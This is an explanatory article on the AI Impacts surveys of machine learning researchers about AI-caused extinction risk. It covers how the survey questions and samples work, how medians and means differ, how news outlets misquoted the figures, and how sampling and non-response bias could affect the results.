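# Surveys of AI researchers as evidence of expert consensus on extinction risk

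## The claim and the surveys behind it

The claim that "experts agree there is a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity" usually goes back to one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with people who publish at the main machine learning venues. Among other things, it asks them how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer has been 5 or 10 percent, depending on the year and the question.

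Journalists have reported those middle answers in quite different ways. Gizmodo, in *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, wrote that "the leading AI scientists" see a 5 percent chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. The Decoder, in *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, took the same survey as evidence that the field has no consensus on the risks. Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, reported that half of the respondents had answered 5 percent or more, and objected to how AI Impacts had framed the question. Some figures do not come from a survey. The number in the L.A. Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) came from staff at the AI company Anthropic. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, had posted that he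 put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

To check such a sentence, a reader needs to know what question the surveyors asked and who answered it. It also matters what respondents meant by "5 percent", how the surveyors combined thousands of answers into one number, and what the experts are said to agree on.

### How the surveys work

AI Impacts runs the surveys with academic co-authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, is by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, including researchers at the universities of Bonn and Oxford. They name two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

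These surveys define an expert as someone who published in the previous year at one of a few top venues. Up to 2022, the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. This definition includes newcomers as well as senior figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reports that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years.

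According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers objections to the method, the group looks for the e-mail address of every author on the list and writes to each one individually. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and people who did not reply got several reminders.

The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and most of it concerns timing. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Each person sees only four of the 39 tasks, because the software randomly selects their questions from a much larger set. Another block concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

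Two types of question mention human extinction, and nearly everyone who takes the survey gets one of each. In the first, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, which AI Impacts introduced after the 2016 round, respondents give a single probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" ("extinction or disempowerment" below). The general version of this second question sets no time limit and doesn't specify how AI would cause the outcome. One variant covers only loss of control over AI, and another covers only the next 100 years.

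The two types of question are similar but not interchangeable. An answer to the "extremely bad" question is the chance of disaster if machines reach that level. The extinction-or-disempowerment question does not assume that they will, so a respondent who doubts that very advanced AI will ever arrive should give it a lower number.

The questions have otherwise stayed almost the same. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote that the second round was as similar to the first as practical. The basic figures for the four rounds follow.

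| Answers collected | Invited | Response rate | Analysed | Median answer, by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | under about 2,350 (implied) | above 15% | 352 | "Extremely bad" outcome: 5% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 (implied) | 17% | 738 | "Extremely bad" outcome: 5%; extinction or disempowerment, general question: 5% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | "Extremely bad" outcome: 5%; extinction or disempowerment, general question: 5% |
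| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment, general question: 10% |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round. The table's entry for that round's response rate is based on a remark by AI Impacts that the rate was somewhat higher than in 2023. The two totals marked "implied" are the number of respondents divided by the response rate.

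The figures for 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so even the newest figure in the series predates 2025. The surveyors dropped 472 of the 2,052 respondents from the analysis after finding that they had invited some people by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents that the same page lists for 2023.

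The "Analysed" column overstates the number of respondents for some of the medians. Because the surveys assigned some questions at random, only 149 people answered the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. Citing the 2022 figure as the view of 738 researchers overstates the sample by a factor of about five. The "extremely bad" question went to everyone, and 2,704 people answered it in 2023.

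The underlying change in concern between 2023 and 2024 was probably much smaller than the rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent, which is why people now quote a range. Grace and colleagues report that 47 percent of those who answered the general question in 2023 already gave a probability of 10 percent or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10, and a few more respondents in every hundred answering 10 or higher is enough to move the median from 5 to 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The response rate also fell by a third between the two rounds, so some of the movement may reflect a different mix of people.

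### What a median of 5 percent is

Suppose five researchers answer the general question with 1, 4, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer when all are ranked, which is 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, which is 80 divided by 5, or 16 percent. Both are correct summaries of the same five answers, but the mean is about three times the median because the two high answers pull it up. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 50 to 90 percent, the mean would rise to 24 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

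The real answers follow much the same pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience that borrowed the AI Impacts wording, gives the 2023 results for the general question as a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A writer can therefore accurately quote either 16 percent to alarm readers or 5 percent to calm them.

Only one of the five imaginary researchers believes that the risk is 5 percent. The median would also be 5 if all five had written 5, or if two had written 0, one had written 5 and two had written 99. The median is only the middle answer, and it doesn't show how far apart the other answers are. In the 2016 survey, each respondent had to divide exactly 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The medians for those outcomes were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, which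 add up to 80, so nobody who followed the instructions can have given that set of answers.

The answers are also subjective probabilities, which express degrees of belief. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. A researcher who answers 5 percent is saying, roughly, that odds of 19 to 1 against would be fair. That researcher also thinks it 95 percent likely that the catastrophe will not happen, though headlines rarely mention this. Two well-informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made an identifiable error.

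The claim "There is a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity" differs from what the surveys found, even setting aside how the question was worded. It presents a belief as a measured fact about the world, and it presents the median answer as a view the whole group shares. AI Impacts words its short summary of the 2023 results more carefully, saying that the median respondent put 5 percent or more on extinction or a similar outcome.

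### What "experts agree" can mean

A consensus is agreement among nearly all relevant experts on one stated proposition. The survey respondents each gave a numerical estimate of extinction risk, and the surveyors then calculated the median. The respondents never voted on a proposition about extinction. Whether experts agree therefore depends on how one interprets the claim, which has at least three possible readings.

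The most modest claim is that the risk is not negligible. Grace defends the surveys mainly on this ground. In the FAQ she writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the answers refute this even if they are poor forecasts. She is right about that much. Whether there is a consensus on this claim depends on what probability counts as negligible. If the threshold is 5 percent, 58 percent of respondents in 2023 reached it on the "extremely bad" question, which is a clear majority but far from nearly all. Someone who considers even a 1 percent chance of extinction intolerable will find more support. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when the question was open-ended. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction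 a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else.

The typical sentence literally claims that the risk is about 5 to 10 percent. This is a much stronger proposition, and the surveys give it the least support. For researchers to agree on this, most answers would have to lie in or near that range, but the mean is three times the median, which rules out a tight cluster. In 2024, across all versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, about a quarter of respondents gave 25 percent or more. Grace and colleagues themselves open their preprint by noting "a lack of apparent consensus among AI experts on the future of AI".

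People also say "experts agree" when they mean that society should do more about the danger. That is a judgement about policy, and it is where the respondents come closest to agreement. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. Pillay (2024), in *Katja Grace*, a profile for TIME, wrote after the 2023 round that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize this work, although the figure was 70 percent. The question also defined safety research broadly, as any AI research that aims mainly at reducing risks, so a respondent could say yes out of concern about deepfakes without considering extinction.

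Support for research does not imply support for slowing down. AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2024, 34 percent chose a slower pace, 34 percent a faster one and 29 percent the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but the newer survey asked about frontier systems rather than AI progress in general, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

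Many readers associate "experts agree" with climate science, because the best-known figure for a scientific consensus is the 97 percent of climate scientists who are said to accept human-caused warming. That figure, which researchers obtained largely by classifying published papers, is the share that accepts a stated proposition, whereas the 5 percent is a median estimate of a probability.

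## Tracing a quoted figure to the question that was asked

The claim "half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction" combines a group of people, an outcome, a probability and a way of summarising many answers. A writer can copy a real number from a real survey and still get one of these wrong. To check a quoted figure, a reader needs four facts about its source:

1. The survey. A link is the quickest route, but for the AI Impacts surveys the number of respondents also identifies the round: "over 700" means 2022, 2,778 means 2023 and 1,580 means 2024.
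2. The exact question, including the outcome, any time limit and any condition, such as assuming that machines will one day do every task better than people.
3. The number of people who answered that question. AI Impacts gives some questions only to randomly chosen groups, so this can be far below the total for the survey.
4. The statistic. It may be a median, a mean, or the share of respondents whose answer reached some threshold.

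The reader then compares each of these with the quoted sentence. Sometimes the search ends at the first step because the figure is one person's opinion rather than a survey result.

### The New York Times essay

One of the best-known versions of the claim appeared in the New York Times in March 2023, in an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. They wrote that a 2022 survey had asked "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about future risk, and that half of these people put the chance that future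 AI causes extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting disempowerment, at 10 percent or more.

The essay links to the survey, which is the 2022 round, and AI Impacts lists the essay among the notable citations on its results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Three questions in that round could have produced the figure, so the question is harder to identify than the survey. The results page gives the medians. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check by Sundin (2023) for the site Warp News, gives the number of people who answered each question.

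| Question in the 2022 survey | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general question | 149 | 5% | less than half |
| Extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control" advanced AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |

The entry "less than half" follows from the median. If the middle one of 149 answers is 5 percent, at least 75 people answered 5 or lower, so at most 74 could have answered 10 or higher.

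The essay's figure almost certainly comes from the question about inability to control AI (the "control question" below). Exactly 81 of the 162 people who answered it gave 10 percent or more. The 48 percent on the "extremely bad" question would also round to a half, but that question doesn't mention disempowerment, and the essay does. Harris was also more specific on his website, which Sundin quotes as referring to the chance that humans go extinct "from their inability to control AI". Harris used nearly the same words on stage, according to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

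Harari and colleagues reported the statistic from the control question correctly, since half of those who answered gave 10 percent or more. They also mentioned disempowerment, which many later writers left out. But they got the number of people wrong. Of the 738 researchers who took part in the survey, only 162 answered this question, so the essay overstates the sample by a factor of about four and a half. The mistake was easy to make because the results page reports the 738 responses and gives no separate count for the control question.

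The smaller number makes the finding less precise but doesn't bias it. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so the 162 should resemble the 738. The sampling error on a share of 50 percent is about plus or minus 8 percentage points with 162 answers, compared with less than 4 points with 738. In the next round, which was larger, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the question, so "half" was at the high end of what AI Impacts later found.

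Leaving out the cause matters more. The control question covers only disasters that happen because people cannot control AI. The essay refers to disasters "from future A.I. systems", which is closer to the general question, where the median was 5 percent. Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause a disaster, so the general question should have drawn higher answers. AI Impacts notes that it drew lower ones and suggests that chance or a common reasoning error could explain this. The essay used the control question's 10 percent without mentioning the 5 percent from the same survey's general question.

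The essay also describes the respondents inaccurately. AI Impacts invited people who had published at either of two machine learning conferences in 2021, regardless of employer, not researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". The comparison with the plane depends on this description, because engineers who built a plane have examined the machine they are judging. Sundin objects that there was no plane yet, or even a blueprint. In his view, asking AI researchers about such a risk was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. His objection is about how much the respondents could know, so it would apply even if the essay had reported the survey perfectly.

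A more accurate but much less striking version of the essay's sentence would read: "In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, half of the 162 who answered one question gave at least a 10 percent chance that people's inability to control AI will lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another 149 answered a more general question, and their median answer was 5 percent."

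Sundin erred in the opposite direction. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had invited and concluded that the question had a response rate of 4 percent. But most participants never saw the question, so they could not have declined to answer it. The survey's response rate was 17 percent. AI Impacts has not published the share who skipped each question in 2022, but it reports that in 2023 an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

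Sundin also proposed, as a parody, that one could equally report that twice as many researchers believe in a good outcome as in a bad one. Of the 559 respondents to the "extremely bad" question, 110 gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 50 percent or more, and 50 gave an extremely bad outcome a chance that high. At least 399 did neither, so his alternative headline also describes a minority.

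The figure lost more detail as other people repeated it. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (April 2023) repeated the essay's sentence, including its mention of 700 researchers. The physicist Max Tegmark, in a passage from TIME that Sundin quotes, wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. He did not mention disempowerment or control. BroBible's headline left out the probability and reported only that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Taken literally, the headline understates the survey result. Only 25 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so about three quarters thought it possible.

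### Errors in reports on the 2023 survey

AI Impacts published the results of its 2023 survey in January 2024, and many news sites covered them within days. Several shortened the outcome to extinction, including Gizmodo in its headline and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) in its opening line. The full wording also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power to shape events. No question in the series covers extinction alone, so how much of the 5 percent refers to it is unknown. The chance of extinction cannot be higher than the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so the shortened version tends to overstate the finding. Lack of space doesn't justify the omission, since AI Impacts fit "human extinction or similar" into a social media post that DailyAI reproduced. Gizmodo also wrote of AI becoming "uncontrollable", which is the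 subject of the control question.

Other reports dropped the words "or more". In the survey, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". The 58 percent includes everyone who answered 10, 30 or 90 percent, so Semafor's version makes the group look less worried and more united than it was. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) gives 5 percent as a minimum in the headline but not in the text. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* also omits the threshold, reporting that "over 1,500" researchers put the chance at 5 percent. That number is probably 58 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the question, which is 1,568.

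Many people answer in round numbers, so a small difference in how a threshold is worded can matter. Everyone who answered exactly 10 percent is included in "at least 10 percent" but not in "more than 10 percent". Even the surveyors were inconsistent on this point. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes a passage from their preprint in which up to 51.4 percent of respondents gave "a greater than 10 percent chance". DailyAI correctly describes the same 51.4 percent as giving at least 10 percent.

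A worse mistake would be to confuse a probability with a share of people. A median of 5 percent means that the middle respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warned against reading it as the share of researchers who expect such an outcome, which would be much less alarming. A reader who made that mistake would conclude that 95 percent of the field sees no danger, but in the 2022 data Grace was discussing, nearly half of respondents gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

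Felton, writing for IFLScience, quoted the question in full but called the 5 percent median a mean. The mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times as high. IT Brew wrote "average", which most people understand as the mean. The same error would be smaller for the "extremely bad" outcome, for which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

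The more recent JLW Newsletter (2026) makes the same sample-size error as the New York Times essay. It gives the correct wording, median and mean but attributes them to all 2,778 respondents. The correct number for the general question, 1,321, appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper's title could mislead someone who sees only the headline number, because the 10 percent is the answer from 241 language models given the AI Impacts question. The paper cautions that the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, so anyone who cites the models and the researchers as two sources that agree may be counting the same evidence twice.

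Some writers have reported a survey majority as unanimous agreement, as Pillay did in TIME by writing "all agree" about safety research. The same article is careful about extinction, reporting that a majority saw a chance of "at least 5%" of that or similarly severe outcomes. Readers can also mistake a signed statement for a survey. The best-known statement, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for action on extinction risk but gives no probability.

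Leaving out disempowerment makes the researchers look more worried about extinction than the survey shows, while dropping "or more" or calling the median a mean makes them look less worried. IT Brew made both kinds of error in one sentence, in which experts "only" gave an "average" of 5 percent for extinction. Carelessness and a wish for brevity explain this pattern better than a general effort to frighten people, although individual writers may still choose the figure that suits their argument.

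### The same percentage for a different outcome

Surveys outside the AI Impacts series use words such as "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study conducted for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts in this one rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic.

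In a scenario without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A disaster that killed nobody could therefore qualify, so these figures are not equivalent to the AI Impacts result with a shorter deadline. The scale also included harms that are hard to count, such as the global collapse of democracy, which is closer to what AI Impacts means by disempowerment.

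Saeri and colleagues acknowledge limits to this threshold. Experts may have thought mainly about one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to estimate. The examples for a given level may also differ in severity. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing the risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Their figures are means, whereas the familiar AI Impacts figures are medians.

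In September 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV placed this study next to AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV stated the study's threshold and presented the study as the less alarming of the two, but a reader who skims the article will still see 10 percent twice. NDTV also reduced the result to a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI. The experts had judged each risk separately, and the highest figure, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe cannot be lower than that, so NDTV understated how likely the panel thought such a catastrophe was.

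A Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr republished in September 2026 uses another threshold. It draws on polls by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. That is roughly 800 million people, far more than in the MIT study but far short of extinction. "A 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could describe a result from any of the three surveys, but it would refer to a different event in each.

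### Estimates from single researchers

Many of the percentages in the news in 2026 did not come from surveys. In the L.A. Times article, the 10 percent estimate is Evan Hubinger's alone and runs to about 2036. The summary at the top of the article attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the deadline to "this decade". That deadline came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

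Other writers kept the estimates separate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists them by name, with Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk at up to 20. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also gives the conditions attached to each estimate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent and gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It makes no sense to average these figures with Hubinger's, because the three men were not answering the same question. The figures also don't show what researchers in general believe, because journalists seek out people who have something dramatic to say.

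Palisade Research, a non-profit that published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. SMARTmania's Czech article on the interviews, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, repeats that warning and then turns to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 for a broader sample. It reports the survey's mean of 18 percent and median of 10 percent, and notes that 1,489 people answered, only about a tenth of those invited.

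Politicians can warn of the danger without quoting a percentage. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged AI companies to pause development because of catastrophic risks, and the L.A. Times account of his letter and the bill that followed mentions no survey. Commentators have used the surveys to argue against deferring to experts at all. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a median answer of 10 percent for 2024, with lower and upper quartiles of 1 and 25 percent. These three figures summarize the answers better than any single number. But his conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" goes further than his evidence, which concerns one question. The same respondents came much closer to agreement on the priority of safety research.

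### How common careful citation is

Careful citations are easy to find, even among the quick reports of January 2024. Scientific American, which was hostile to the survey, kept both "5 percent or more" and the full wording of the outcome. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept the threshold and a condition that most reports left out, that AI must first overtake humans. However, it called that condition "superintelligence", whereas AI Impacts treats machines that are vastly better than humans as a further step, which may come years after high-level machine intelligence or not at all.

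Judged only on the threshold, Scientific American, the Washington Examiner, DailyAI and TIME got it right. Gizmodo, IT Brew, Semafor and BroBible did not, and FOX 9 gave both a correct and an incorrect version. These nine outlets are not a random sample, so the even split can't be used to estimate an error rate for the press as a whole.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) is probably the most thorough newspaper account of the 2024 survey. It gives the mean, the median, the number of invitations and the response rate. It explains that the outcome is broader than extinction and that the percentages are expert judgements about an unprecedented event, not measured frequencies. It also notes that the answers were more than 18 months old and that the respondents do not represent the whole AI industry.

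## Who was asked and who answered

A writer can quote a survey correctly and still mislead readers if the people who answered differ from the group the writer is describing. The list of people to survey, called the sampling frame, may leave out some of the relevant experts. The people who reply may also hold different views from those who don't, which causes non-response bias. Even a very high response rate can't make up for experts missing from the list, so it makes sense to check the list first.

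### Who is on the list

The list consists of researchers who recently published at one of five conferences or in one journal. Most of these venues are conferences because machine learning researchers publish most of their work there. AI Impacts describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in its FAQ as the top machine learning conferences. It ranks AAAI and IJCAI slightly lower and notes that they cover a wider range of AI topics.

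The main strength of this rule is that it doesn't depend on researchers' opinions. A researcher who finds extinction by AI absurd gets onto the list in the same way as one who worries about it, and nobody at AI Impacts decides who counts as an expert. The rule doesn't depend on seniority either, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on answers to the "extremely bad" question.

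The change from two venues to six in 2023 could have made the survey rounds hard to compare. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 58 percent of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the added venues probably don't explain much of the change in responses between 2022 and 2023.

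The 2024 list included people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake, and 472 of them replied, making up 23 percent of respondents. Removing them was the right decision, but it makes the response rate uncertain. The reported 10 percent is 2,052 replies divided by 19,874 invitations, and both numbers include people invited by mistake. If those people replied as often as everyone else, the rate among the correctly invited was also about 10 percent. If they replied less often, it was above 10 percent. If they all replied, it was about 8 percent (1,580 out of 19,402).

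The list also leaves out many people whom a newspaper reader would call AI experts. The most important group missing is probably staff at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports the surveyors' warning that these companies publish less and less at the six venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. The AI Impacts surveys cannot confirm or refute his claim, because many of the people he was describing are not on the list.

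Some evidence suggests that company researchers see things differently from academics. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively, though 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Scepticism about explosive growth doesn't imply a low estimate of extinction risk, and 25 interviews can't establish the average view in either group. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was at least 5 percent among both industry and university respondents, but the industry group included only people who still publish.

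If frontier staff are more worried than academics, the AI Impacts figures are too low to represent everyone who works on AI. But some people may have joined frontier companies because they consider the risk small or manageable. The same selection could affect machine learning as a whole, since a student who thought AI likely to end in disaster might have chosen another field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone can be optimistic about progress and still fear its results, so it is unclear whether this over-representation raises or lowers the risk estimates.

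Economists, historians and political scientists are not on the list either, unless they have co-authored a machine learning paper. Yet the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how governments, companies and armies behave. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in such non-technical factors. People who specialise in catastrophic risk are on the list only if they publish at these venues, and they make up a small part of it. The respondents are therefore better described as "machine learning researchers" than as "AI experts", which suggests a wider group than AI Impacts surveyed.

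### What other groups answer

Three polls from 2026 give an idea of how much the results can depend on the group surveyed. The table compares them with the latest AI Impacts round.

| Group | Answers collected | Event in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
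| 89 people at a Harvard book event | March 2026, before the talk | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | 2026 | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | No median; highest answers 60–80% |

The 59 people in the second row attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading figures in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Their mean answer was 34 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among machine learning authors in 2023. The summit question did not mention AI, so it also covered other causes, and one attendee attributed most of his estimate to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of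 civilisation. But the question's deadline of 2100 should have lowered the answers.

Selection affected this group at least twice. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the published results include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 is also unlikely to make a career of working on it. The poll can't show whether the median is high because specialists know something other researchers don't or because people who were already worried became specialists.

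The Harvard figure comes from people who chose to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin led the discussion. They polled the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent band before the talk to the 60 to 80 percent band after it. They had also changed the AI Impacts question to have people assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which may have raised the answers.

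This poll shows why a high response rate isn't enough. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered the first questionnaire, or about 72 percent, far higher than in any AI Impacts survey. But even if all 180 had answered, the result would have described only people who chose to attend an evening talk arguing that AI may kill everyone. Familiarity with the subject does not seem to explain their high estimates. In answers given before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people knew about the arguments and how high they put the risk.

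The audience was also asked that evening whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed. In polls with the same wording, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have changed between these dates, but the audience and the undergraduates, both at Harvard, differed by more than 50 percentage points.

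The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts, probably a less one-sided group. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news summary by Omni, reports that they disagreed deeply. Three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers University, put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Other participants called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others said that too little is known to make any estimate. A headline about the three professors would be accurate, but it would describe the views of only 6 percent of the panel.

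A median that leaves out people who declined to give a number describes only those who were willing to guess. Almost everyone who sees an AI Impacts question answers it, so researchers who consider such estimates meaningless have either guessed anyway or never started the survey.

Researchers in a neighbouring field were also divided, although their survey asked whether they agreed with a statement rather than asking for a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who published at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group (about 5 percent) took part, so that result also depends heavily on who replied.

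### What the missing replies could hide

The response rates of 10 to 17 percent in the last three AI Impacts rounds are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and the expected rate was about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another large survey of AI researchers, from University College London, had a rate of 4 percent. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, which depends on whether the decision to reply is related to a person's views. If it isn't, even a survey with a 10 percent response rate gives an unbiased result.

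The strictest test assumes nothing about the people who did not respond. In 2024, 51 percent of those who answered any version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question gave a probability of 10 percent or more. Suppose AI Impacts had invited 1,000 people. At a response rate of 10 percent, 100 would have replied, and 51 of them would have given a probability of 10 percent or more. The share among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from about 5 percent (51 people), if none of the other 900 would have given such an answer, to about 95 percent (951 people), if all of them would have.

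The general calculation is short. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents above some threshold, and q the unknown share above it among people who did not reply. The true share for the whole list is then

true share = rp + (1 − r)q.

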